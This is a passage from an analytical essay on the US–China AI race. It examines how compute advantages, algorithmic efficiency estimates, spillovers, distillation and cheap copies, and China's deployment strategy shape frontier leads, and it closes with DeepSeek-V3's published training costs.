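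The fivefold American advantage in compute overstates the lead of any one American company, because the country's chips are spread across many companies and uses. In the scenario, China gathers two-thirds of its chips into one national project with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15–20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much. If effective compute grows 6-fold a year, that gives the company a lead of about three to five months, close to the group's forecast. Washington could widen the gap by pooling American chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading labs together probably hold less than half of the world total.

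The essay also considers whether China could make up the difference with research talent. It describes a Chinese talent advantage as doubtful, since the United States recruits worldwide, but assumes a two- to fourfold advantage for the sake of argument. In the group's model, even a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, so the essay concludes that a two- to fourfold advantage "barely even registers".

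That comparison is misleading because the rival's compute lead is also small. Under Greenblatt's formula, a project with twice the researchers and half the compute would find new methods slightly faster than its rival. With four times the researchers, it would find them over 50% faster. Talent may count for less as AI takes over research, because the number of AI researchers a country can run depends on its chips. The AI Futures Project also argues that algorithmic secrets leak too easily for either side to stay far ahead on methods.

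### A fixed compute ratio can buy fewer months

Anthropic's two figures, an 11-fold compute advantage and a lead of 12 to 24 months, are consistent only at certain rates of growth in effective compute. If both sides get every new method at once, a one-year lead requires a compute ratio equal to the yearly growth in effective compute. An 11-fold advantage therefore gives a lead of 24 months if effective compute grows 3.3-fold a year, 12 months if it grows 11-fold, and less if it grows faster.

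This is awkward for Anthropic, which says in its paper that it expects progress to accelerate. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index had recently grown almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. More recently, the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result in detail.

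If both countries doubled their pace, the same compute ratio would give the leader half as many months' lead. But METR's finding covers one American company, and if only the leader has sped up, its lead should grow. Anthropic can also reply that each month matters more when progress is fast, since a lab six months ahead may have far better AI researchers working for it. These numbers also support Anthropic's campaign against distillation, because a delay in copying adds months to a lead even when growth is very fast.

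### Could demand run out?

Demand for computing has saturated before. Epoch AI recounts that the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, and that for decades Americans responded by spending more on it. Computers grew from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. That share fell after the dot-com crash and was about 0.6% in early 2025. One explanation is that most people who wanted a computer or a phone already had one, and a second added little.

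AI use showed signs of something similar at the end of 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that about 90% of use went to models that scored about 0.6 or lower on an index of ability, although the best available model scored above 0.7. People used stronger models for programming than for translation, where cheap ones were good enough.

But the same data also show buyers spending their savings on better models, much as Amodei said developers do. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, while the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly stable. Revenue has also kept growing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026.

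Epoch AI thinks demand for AI could avoid levelling off as demand for phones did, if AI can do people's jobs. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, so if compute spending rose to match them, it would grow about a hundredfold as a share of the economy. A government that wants to outdo a rival's cyberweapons also has less reason to settle for "good enough" than a customer buying translation. Demand may well level off first in ordinary products and last in the areas where states compete most directly.

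### The proponents' stake in chip controls

Anthropic has a commercial interest in everything its 2028 paper asks of Washington. Tighter chip controls and penalties for distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and promoting American AI abroad would help it find customers. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei said that DeepSeek was perhaps joining the handful of companies able to train frontier models. He added that a model's strength accounted for 80 to 90% of how much it mattered as a competitor. By that account, anything that weakens Chinese models reduces the competition Anthropic faces.

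This is a reason to check the company's numbers, but the argument doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. The AI Futures Project would prefer the two countries to stop racing and agree on a framework for developing AI. It still concludes that compute will decide the contest if they race, and that enforcing the chip controls matters most for an American lead.

Nvidia has the opposite interest, because the controls reduce its sales, and it argues that withholding its chips sends customers to Huawei. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this was probably right over 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on the same timing. If AI does not take over AI research until the 2030s, when China may be making large numbers of its own chips, the group agrees that China will be in a strong position.

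## The case that efficiency takes pressure off the race

Both arguments so far assume firms and states want to be first. Cheaper AI could also weaken that desire. If rivals can copy an advance within months, there is less reason to pay to be first. And if cheap models are good enough for most purposes, a state may prefer to use them instead of trying to build the most advanced ones. Few people defend this view outright, though many make some of the claims behind it.

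### When rivals can copy a lead

In July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5's outputs but published no proof, and Moonshot replied that 37 days would have been too short to do so. In *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*, the blogger ignacyr (2026) concluded that trailing now costs so much less than leading that firms may lose interest in being first. ignacyr compares the leader to the front rider in a cycling race, who does the most work and often loses to someone just behind.

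Economists use the word "spillovers" for the benefits that one firm's research brings to others. The standard model comes from Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*. With two firms, it comes down to

a firm's knowledge = its own research spending + θ × its rival's research spending

where θ runs from 0 (nothing leaks) to 1 (everything does). If θ is 0.8, a firm that spends another $10 million on research also gives its rival $8 million worth of knowledge. Only $2 million worth sets it apart, so it has less reason to spend. *GATE* can allow for the same problem with a setting that lowers the return on research.

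Leaks also make research money go further. If each firm needs $18 million worth of knowledge, it has to spend $18 million when nothing leaks but only $10 million when θ is 0.8. Research budgets could therefore fall by 44% without slowing progress.

To see why the length of a lead matters, suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and $1 billion to copy, and stays useful for 24 months. It earns the leader $1.5 billion a month until the follower copies it, and then each earns $0.3 billion a month.

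| Time until the follower has a copy | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $11.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 6 months | $4.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 3 months | $0.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 2 months | –$0.4 billion | $5.6 billion |

When the lead lasts less than six months, each firm would rather follow than lead, as long as the other firm leads. At three months, leading is still better than doing nothing, so one of them will probably do it. At two months, leading loses money, and progress at the frontier stalls unless someone has another reason to pay for it.

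Faster growth in effective compute lets the follower copy sooner, which hurts the leader, but efficiency also makes leading cheaper. If developing and copying both cost half as much, then with a three-month wait the leader and the follower each make $5.8 billion, so waiting no longer pays better. Cheaper training discourages leaders only if it helps copying more than original development.

### Mixed evidence from other industries

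Levin and Reiss (1989), in *Cost-Reducing and Demand-Creating R&D with Spillovers*, separated how much knowledge leaks from how useful it is to the firms that receive it. They estimated that in American manufacturing, more leakage lowers research spending relative to sales, while more useful shared knowledge raises it by making a firm's own research more productive. This helps explain why some industries with large spillovers still spend heavily on research.

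Economists still disagreed in 2005 about whether spillovers reduce research in practice, according to Ceccagnoli (2005) in *Firm Heterogeneity, Imitation, and the Incentives for Cost Reducing R&D Effort*. Spillovers may not reduce it, in part because a firm has to do its own research to make use of anyone else's. Ceccagnoli also found, using a 1994 survey of American industrial labs, that spillovers discouraged a firm's research less when more of its competitors did no research themselves.

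Frontier AI looks a lot like these exceptions. Few firms can copy a frontier model quickly, and those few have large research teams. Epoch AI notes that several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own within months, some using several times less training compute. But even a lab that understood a new method the day it was released would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and Epoch AI doubts that spillovers can make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

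### Cheap copies may hurt other followers most

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models a market in which a competitor trains on an established firm's outputs and undercuts its price. Suppose the original has quality 1 and is priced at 0.5, and the value users place on quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half of them buy it. If a copy half as good comes out, its owner earns the most by charging 0.125, a quarter of the original's price. The established firm's share of all users then falls from a half to a quarter.

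The model treats the quality of the original as fixed, so it does not show whether the firm would stop investing in better AI models. It does suggest ways to protect the profit from leading. A large enough penalty deters detectable copying, and the established firm can also sell a cheap distilled version of its own AI model.

Investors' reaction to K3 suggests that it threatened the leading labs less than it threatened other followers. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, found that shares in the Chinese labs Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17% around K3's release, while futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5% and 2%. Other news was also moving markets on those days, so K3 may not have caused all of these falls. Still, they fit Taboga's explanation that customers, cloud services and bundled products protect large firms,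 while a small lab with a slightly worse model has little else to protect it. Quick copying could therefore reduce the number of followers without greatly easing the pressure on the leading firms.

### Putting cheap models to work

China's government seems more interested in using AI than in building the most capable system. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Their "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

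Robots are a large part of China's plan. According to Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer's *Embodied AI* (2025), Beijing believes dominance in AI will come from systems that act in the physical world. Chan points to China's strength in manufacturing and to a new $138 billion state venture fund with such systems as a key target.

Chinese firms also give away many of their best models. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads. Before K3, China's top model cost about $1.71 per million tokens to run, compared with $11.25 for the top American one. Osaji thinks Beijing is betting that the country whose systems the world uses may dominate AI, even if another country has the most powerful model.

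Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls China's strategy "fast follow". In this account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it accepts models one or two years behind America's and tries to win by putting them into robots, drones and weapons sooner. That would take some pressure off the contest over training, but the rivalry would still be tense.

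It is hard to tell how far China chose this course and how far it was pushed into it, because a government content with second place would behave much like one waiting for more chips. Chan says that Chinese labs work so hard on efficiency largely because they are short of chips and capital. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and Chan compares Beijing's drive to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. In *China is betting on spreading AI*, Choyleva (2026) argues that China can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time.

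### Equal models, unequal capacity

The argument for deployment also has an American version. Heim's ChinaTalk essay *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (reprinted by RAND, a policy research institute, as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year and told Washington not to panic. A country with little compute can still concentrate enough of it on one excellent model, but it can't produce AI at scale.

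Heim suggests thinking of AI systems as remote employees. With about ten times China's compute, the United States could run about ten times as many of them, in drug discovery, logistics and AI research. An efficiency gain that both countries share would not change that ratio.

K3's release showed how much capacity matters. Taboga reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for a time because it could not serve them all. Heim's forecast of parity was less accurate, since in April 2026 Chan still put China's top models at least several months behind.

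If Heim is right, Washington could stay calm when a rival's model briefly matches its best, but it would have no reason to buy fewer chips. The race would shift from building the best model to having the most total computing capacity, which is also expensive.

### What if the first to automate AI research wins?

The main objection is that this argument doesn't apply to a state that expects the winner to take everything. In the three-month row of the table, following earns $4.5 billion more than leading. If being first also brought a 0.5% chance of a prize worth $1 trillion, that chance would be worth $5 billion, enough to make leading the better choice. If the state also feared its rival winning the prize, a smaller chance or a smaller prize would be enough.

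The prize people have in mind is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, describes it as a spectrum. At one end, labs use AI to write code and tune chips, as they have long done. At the other, models would build their successors without human help, which is not yet possible but may be close. Rhodium thinks the central question for American technology policy is whether reaching that point would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have more gradual effects.

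Suppose the leader automates its research four months before the follower. If automation makes research ten times as fast, the leader gains 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace before the follower automates. If it makes research only 1.5 times as fast, the leader gains six months' worth, which a follower might well copy. Belief in a large speedup can drive spending even if no one knows how much research has actually sped up.

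According to Rhodium, Anthropic and many "tech hawks" expect a decisive lead and think the United States has a limited time, perhaps months, to use its advantage in compute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends chip controls on similar grounds. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) sums up part of Patel's case as the claim that AI would give China a decisive advantage in a military conflict. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance spread through American policy circles after ChatGPT's release.

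Rhodium places Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, on the other side of the debate, along with other technology figures who have influence in Washington. They see self-improvement as another step in AI's normal development and think tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also questions whether the first country to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage.

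Anthropic and Nvidia both have money at stake in this dispute. Huang's version of the gradual view is not an argument for a smaller race, since Nvidia does well when everyone keeps buying chips.

Belief in a decisive lead also makes it harder to slow down. Rhodium points out that if self-improvement is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can slow down only if China does too, which becomes an argument for the strictest possible controls. China's strategy suggests that its leaders don't share this belief. Astral Codex Ten argues that a government expecting superintelligence would not be so calm about being one or two years behind.

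### Few signs of a slower race

Frontier budgets have grown so far, whereas this view predicts that they should level off or fall as copying gets easier. Taboga found that in the 18 months after DeepSeek R1, demand for AI chips did not decline and people used both open and closed models more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share-sale prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute. Mowshowitz also reports that the company's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

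Leaders might also release models more slowly, to give competitors less to copy. ignacyr expected this and thought it would take a few months to judge. Taboga reports that American firms instead answered K3 with a quick series of new products. They could still withhold their strongest models, but that would reduce copying without slowing development.

The other sign would be a government that accepts second place. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, found that neither government gave up on scale after R1 came out. American officials treated efficient Chinese models as a reason to build data centres faster. China's state news agency celebrated R1 as having put China in the lead, which suggests that second place was not good enough. China's focus on deployment is the best evidence for this view, but chip shortages could explain it equally well. It would be stronger evidence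 if Chinese labs gained access to far more compute and still used most of it to run existing models.

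## How fast efficiency has improved, and why estimates disagree

Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves range from about twofold to about 60-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need more than three years of algorithmic progress to match what the leader can do today at the lowest rate, and about seven months at the highest. The estimates differ so much partly because researchers use "efficiency" to describe measurements of different things.

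### How researchers measure it

A new method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the operations needed for a given result, can change with the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat it as a function of compute and not as a fixed number. (Three of them also wrote *Meek Models*.)

Historical studies collect results from many published models, estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute, and credit the rest to better methods. This captures everything developers changed, but newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Ablation experiments isolate the effect of one improvement by training the same model with and without it, but few researchers can afford to run them on large models.

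AI companies can estimate efficiency gains from their own scaling curves. Davidson gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency improved about 3.3-fold. But in a run of only 10²⁵ operations, the 2026 methods might match what the 2025 methods could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. The first figure is higher because some of the new methods work better in larger runs. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from the first kind of calculation.

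### From twofold to 60-fold a year

The best-known historical estimate is in Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Using data from hundreds of models, they estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Over roughly the same period, the compute used in training runs grew about ten-millionfold. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill (2025), who argued that the estimate attributes gains from larger runs to better methods and that the 22,000-fold figure may be ten times too high. Correcting for this would lower the annual rate to about twofold.

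A later paper by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives a rate of about sixfold. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the paper uses overlaps between them to place models of different ages on a single scale of ability. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level falls.

In their "secret sauce" study, Mertens and colleagues compared models from late 2022 to autumn 2023 with models from mid-2024 to early 2025. The factor of 7.5 for shared methods works out to about 3.4-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of those two periods. On hard mathematics problems the factor was 11, or about 4.4-fold a year.

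The same study's figures are much higher for reaching a modest fixed score, first passed in January 2023. The compute needed fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. If those reductions took until March 2025, the rates are about sixfold and 60-fold a year. The second rate happens to match the figure in the title of MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

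These rates measure how quickly developers catch up with an old ability. They are high partly because each comparison uses the most efficient model anyone has made, and efficiency varies widely. Even among models from the same developer, those near the top of the range used compute about 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Some developers also train small models with the help of stronger ones, which someone must first pay to develop. The cost of an old ability can therefore fall 60-fold while methods at the frontier improve far more slowly.

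### Methods that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain but could account for only a small part of it. They trained small language models, removing one well-known improvement at a time, such as a better way of adjusting the model's numbers during training. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the improvements combined gave only 7.9-fold, because several overlapped. Published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10, leaving the total at small scale below 100-fold.

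They then tested whether some gains grow with the size of the run. Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs, which read text one piece at a time. Transformers, which replaced them, process the pieces together. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the compute developers were using in 2017, the extrapolated gain was about 77-fold.

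The other method that depended on scale was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Developers had been following a 2020 rule that put too much compute into model size, and in 2022 the "Chinchilla" paper showed that model size and data should grow in proportion. The change matters little in small runs but more in large ones.

Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, all the improvements together increased efficiency by a factor of 3,360. The change to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7. Because these factors multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where the two make up 88% of the total. The exact split is uncertain because the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than frontier models of 2023. Even so, a collection of small improvements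 that work equally well at every scale seems unlikely to account for the historical gain.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* reaches a similar view of the transformer, based on the original translation experiments. The small transformer matched or beat a system trained with 23 times as much compute, and the large one performed about as well as a system trained with 52 times as much. Estimates for individual techniques can still differ a lot. The paper estimates that mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each piece of text, improves efficiency by a factor of about 7, whereas Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 2.

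To see why such methods favour whoever has more compute, suppose the removable part of the loss falls as *C*^(−0.12) with an old method and as *C*^(−0.15) with a new one. For the old method to match the new one, it needs

*C*_old = *k* · *C*_new^(0.15/0.12) = *k* · *C*_new^1.25

where *k* is a constant. If two developers both adopt the new method and one has ten times the other's training compute, its lead in effective compute rises from 10-fold to about 18-fold (10^1.25).

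How scale-dependent methods affect the time lead depends on whether the follower can buy more chips. If all progress comes from larger runs, the time lead stays the same, because the follower still has to wait until its own run is as large as the leader's is now. If the follower's compute can't grow and it relies on other methods that triple its effective compute each year, the wait grows from about 25 months to 31. Scale-dependent methods therefore hurt a follower most when export controls or a lack of money stop it from expanding.

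But a developer doesn't need the most compute in the world to benefit. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that mixture of experts helps most in training runs above about 10²³ operations, a scale well within the reach of Chinese labs. DeepSeek V3, which uses the method, performed as well as or better than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for Llama.

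Gundlach and colleagues also question yearly rates of algorithmic progress more generally. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so part of the measured progress may have come from a few old ideas becoming more valuable as runs grew, rather than from a steady flow of new ones. If runs stopped growing, measured algorithmic progress would slow too. A country with few chips would then have slower algorithmic progress as well as smaller runs.

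### Better data or better models

Developers can also gain efficiency by improving their training text. Gundlach and colleagues left this out of their total because published estimates were so uncertain. Patel and Han (2026) tested it directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

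At that size, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were searching much larger parts of the web and training classifiers to pick out useful pages. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

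A run of 10¹⁹ operations is a million times smaller than one of 10²⁵, and Patel and Han think the result may not carry over to large runs. A small model can absorb little, so it gains a lot from carefully chosen text. A large model can absorb more, and if its developer filters the text too strictly, the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which gives worse results than a bigger collection of lower quality. The 3.7 figure may also understate the value of better model designs, because many of them keep very large runs from failing, a benefit that such a small experiment can't measure.

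The experiment also covers only public methods. It leaves out everything after pretraining, as well as synthetic data (text written by AI models), which frontier labs use widely. Its low yearly rate is therefore best read as applying to public pretraining methods in small runs. The rate inside a frontier lab could be much higher.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

The main public evidence for 2026 is an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, which found that the loss of OpenAI's models began falling seven times faster. They fitted two straight lines to the data OpenAI published for 13 of its models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The analysis measures how quickly loss fell, so it does not show that algorithms improved seven times faster.

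The gain in effective compute implied by a fall in loss depends on how much of the loss can be removed, which is unknown for OpenAI's test text. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902, and its GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. With the exponent of 0.155 from *Meek Models*, that fall would take about 4 times the effective compute if the irreducible part is 0.2, about 8 times if it is 0.4, and about 58 times if it is 0.6. Some of the increase would come from larger runs and some from better methods.

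Loss may also have fallen faster recently partly because delayed improvements arrived together. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the old pace and a quarter of the new one.

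Anthropic's figures allow a rough test. If the break came from a backlog at OpenAI, a rival without the backlog should show a smaller one. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, lists the losses of successive Claude models:

| Claude models | Loss at start | Loss at end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2026 | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.020 |
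| April to November 2026, released models | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.022 |
| April to November 2026, including internal models | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.043 |

Anthropic's loss fell no more than about twice as fast as before, even with its best internal model included. The two companies use different test text, so their losses aren't directly comparable, and seven months is a short time. Still, the comparison suggests that part of OpenAI's sudden improvement was specific to OpenAI.

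Capability tests show a smaller change as well. METR put the acceleration in OpenAI's loss at 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心, but found nothing of that size in Epoch AI's capability index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR later suggested that the results differ because models vary in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and loss doesn't measure this.

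The opposite happened in earlier years, when ability rose while loss hardly moved. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. Most of those gains came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three models but scored only 137. An estimate based on pretraining loss would have missed the gains from GPT-4o to o3, and it may now exaggerate the acceleration, because loss doesn't track ability closely.

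### Compute or algorithms at the frontier

The sharpest disagreement is over what makes the best models perform well. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had become the main source of growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single training run.

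Anthropic has a reason to stress this, since investors and customers will think better of a company that trains more efficiently than its rivals. Co-founder Sam McCandlish says Anthropic believes it is more efficient, but that it can't see other developers' training data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He adds that disclosing the compute figures puts the company at a competitive disadvantage.

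The two claims cover different years. The "secret sauce" data end in March 2025, before most of the models Kaplan describes. Kaplan's figure is also an upper limit, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic's training runs have grown. A company whose runs grew from 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have increased its compute ninefold and still be under the limit.

Estimates also differ in how they divide credit between algorithms and compute. Suppose a new method makes no difference at 10²³ operations but gives a tenfold gain at 10²⁵. If a developer adopts it while scaling its runs from 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations, its effective compute rises a thousandfold. A hundredfold comes from the larger runs, and the remaining tenfold requires both the larger runs and the new method. Mertens and colleagues assume that extra compute brings the same benefit whatever methods a model uses, so their calculation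 would credit much of that tenfold gain to compute. A company that calculated how many operations its old method would have needed to reach the same performance would credit all of it to the algorithm.

Accounting for research compute narrows the disagreement further. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* shows how much compute Anthropic now buys, so its training runs can stay modest while its total compute use grows quickly.

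### Do inflated compute figures explain the conflict?

Frontier developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. If those estimates are too high, a study that relies on them will attribute too much of AI progress to compute and too little to better methods. McCandlish says people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

In a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov responded to Anthropic's disclosure by revising an estimate of the compute behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models. The old guess was 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and Nesov now thinks the true figure could be about a quarter of that. The confusion is partly over what counts as an operation, because chips can do roughly twice as many calculations in the same time if they use less precise numbers. The same chips running for the same number of days can therefore give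 two different totals. Nesov also notes that Anthropic said "most" models, so its largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶.

The figures in the "secret sauce" study also look too high. The study reports an almost 5,000-fold rise in compute from the best model in its first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best in its last, GPT-4.5. It calculates compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of training tokens. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Multiplying by 5,000 gives about 4 × 10²⁷ for GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. That is more than twice what Nesov expects for the large model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027.

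The comparison also starts too low, well below the true frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, within the study's first period, and it was much stronger than Llama 2 and took over 10²⁵ operations to train.

Changing the rise in compute while keeping the factor of 7.5 for shared methods shows how much these problems matter. The last column gives compute's share of the combined gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

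| Assumption | Rise in compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 5,000-fold | 81% |
| GPT-4.5's compute was a tenth of the estimate | 500-fold | 76% |
| The comparison starts with GPT-4, at 10²⁵ | 420-fold | 75% |
| Both corrections | 42-fold | 65% |

This is simpler than the study's own method, which also allows for differences between developers and between models. Better methods might account for some of the missing compute, which would lower compute's shares further. In the second row, for example, compute's share would be 59% if better methods made up for the whole missing factor of ten. But the study rates GPT-4.5 as unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, and a compute figure that is too high would make it look that way. Correcting the figure would partly just remove this apparent inefficiency.

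Inflated figures probably explain some of the conflict between estimates, but not most of it. Compute still appears to have contributed more than shared methods up to early 2025. For 2026, Anthropic's disclosure is good evidence that algorithms have become more important, at least at one company. Measuring how much more important would require compute figures for successive Claude models.

### What the estimates imply for the three views

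The table shows how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if its training compute stayed at a tenth of the leader's and it received every efficiency gain immediately.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public data and model designs in small runs | 1.9-fold | 44 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Historical progress in language models | 2.5-fold | 30 months |
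| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared across the field | 3.4-fold | 22 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Ability across many benchmarks | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | Cheapest run by any developer to reach a modest score | 60-fold | 7 months |

The last row describes abilities that were already far behind the frontier, which limits its support for the view that cheaper training erodes leads. It is useful to a government estimating how soon many others will have a particular dangerous ability. The middle rows are a better guide to how quickly China could match America's best current model. They assume that China gets every method immediately and that the methods work as well in smaller runs, so the true wait could be longer.

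The "secret sauce" study and the work on scale-dependent methods best support the view that the biggest spender wins. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the version of that view in which a lead depends on the largest single run. An H100 chip working at 40% of its capacity performs about 1.2 × 10²² operations a year, so about 33,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of the same generation by early 2025, though some were slower. If a frontier model takes no more than 10²⁶ operations, China has enough chips for the run. But it may lack the method and the research compute to find it, and larger American budgets are still an advantage there.

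The view that efficiency gains ease the race is right only if copying gets cheaper faster than leading does. The falling cost of older abilities is consistent with this, since a 60-fold yearly saving far exceeds any estimate for shared methods. But a state that waits for the saving gets a modest, older ability, and the leader's own costs are falling too. If Kaplan is right that better methods now drive progress at the frontier, leading has also become cheaper for any lab that can find those methods, and a state that can find them has less reason to follow.

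## What training costs, and where the savings have gone

DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, is the best-documented case of cheap training near the frontier, because DeepSeek published how many chip-hours the final run took. Investors took the low figure to mean that the industry would need fewer chips. Company accounts from the next two years show how spending changed and, to some extent, what it bought.

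### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) prices the work at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
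| Later training, including reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

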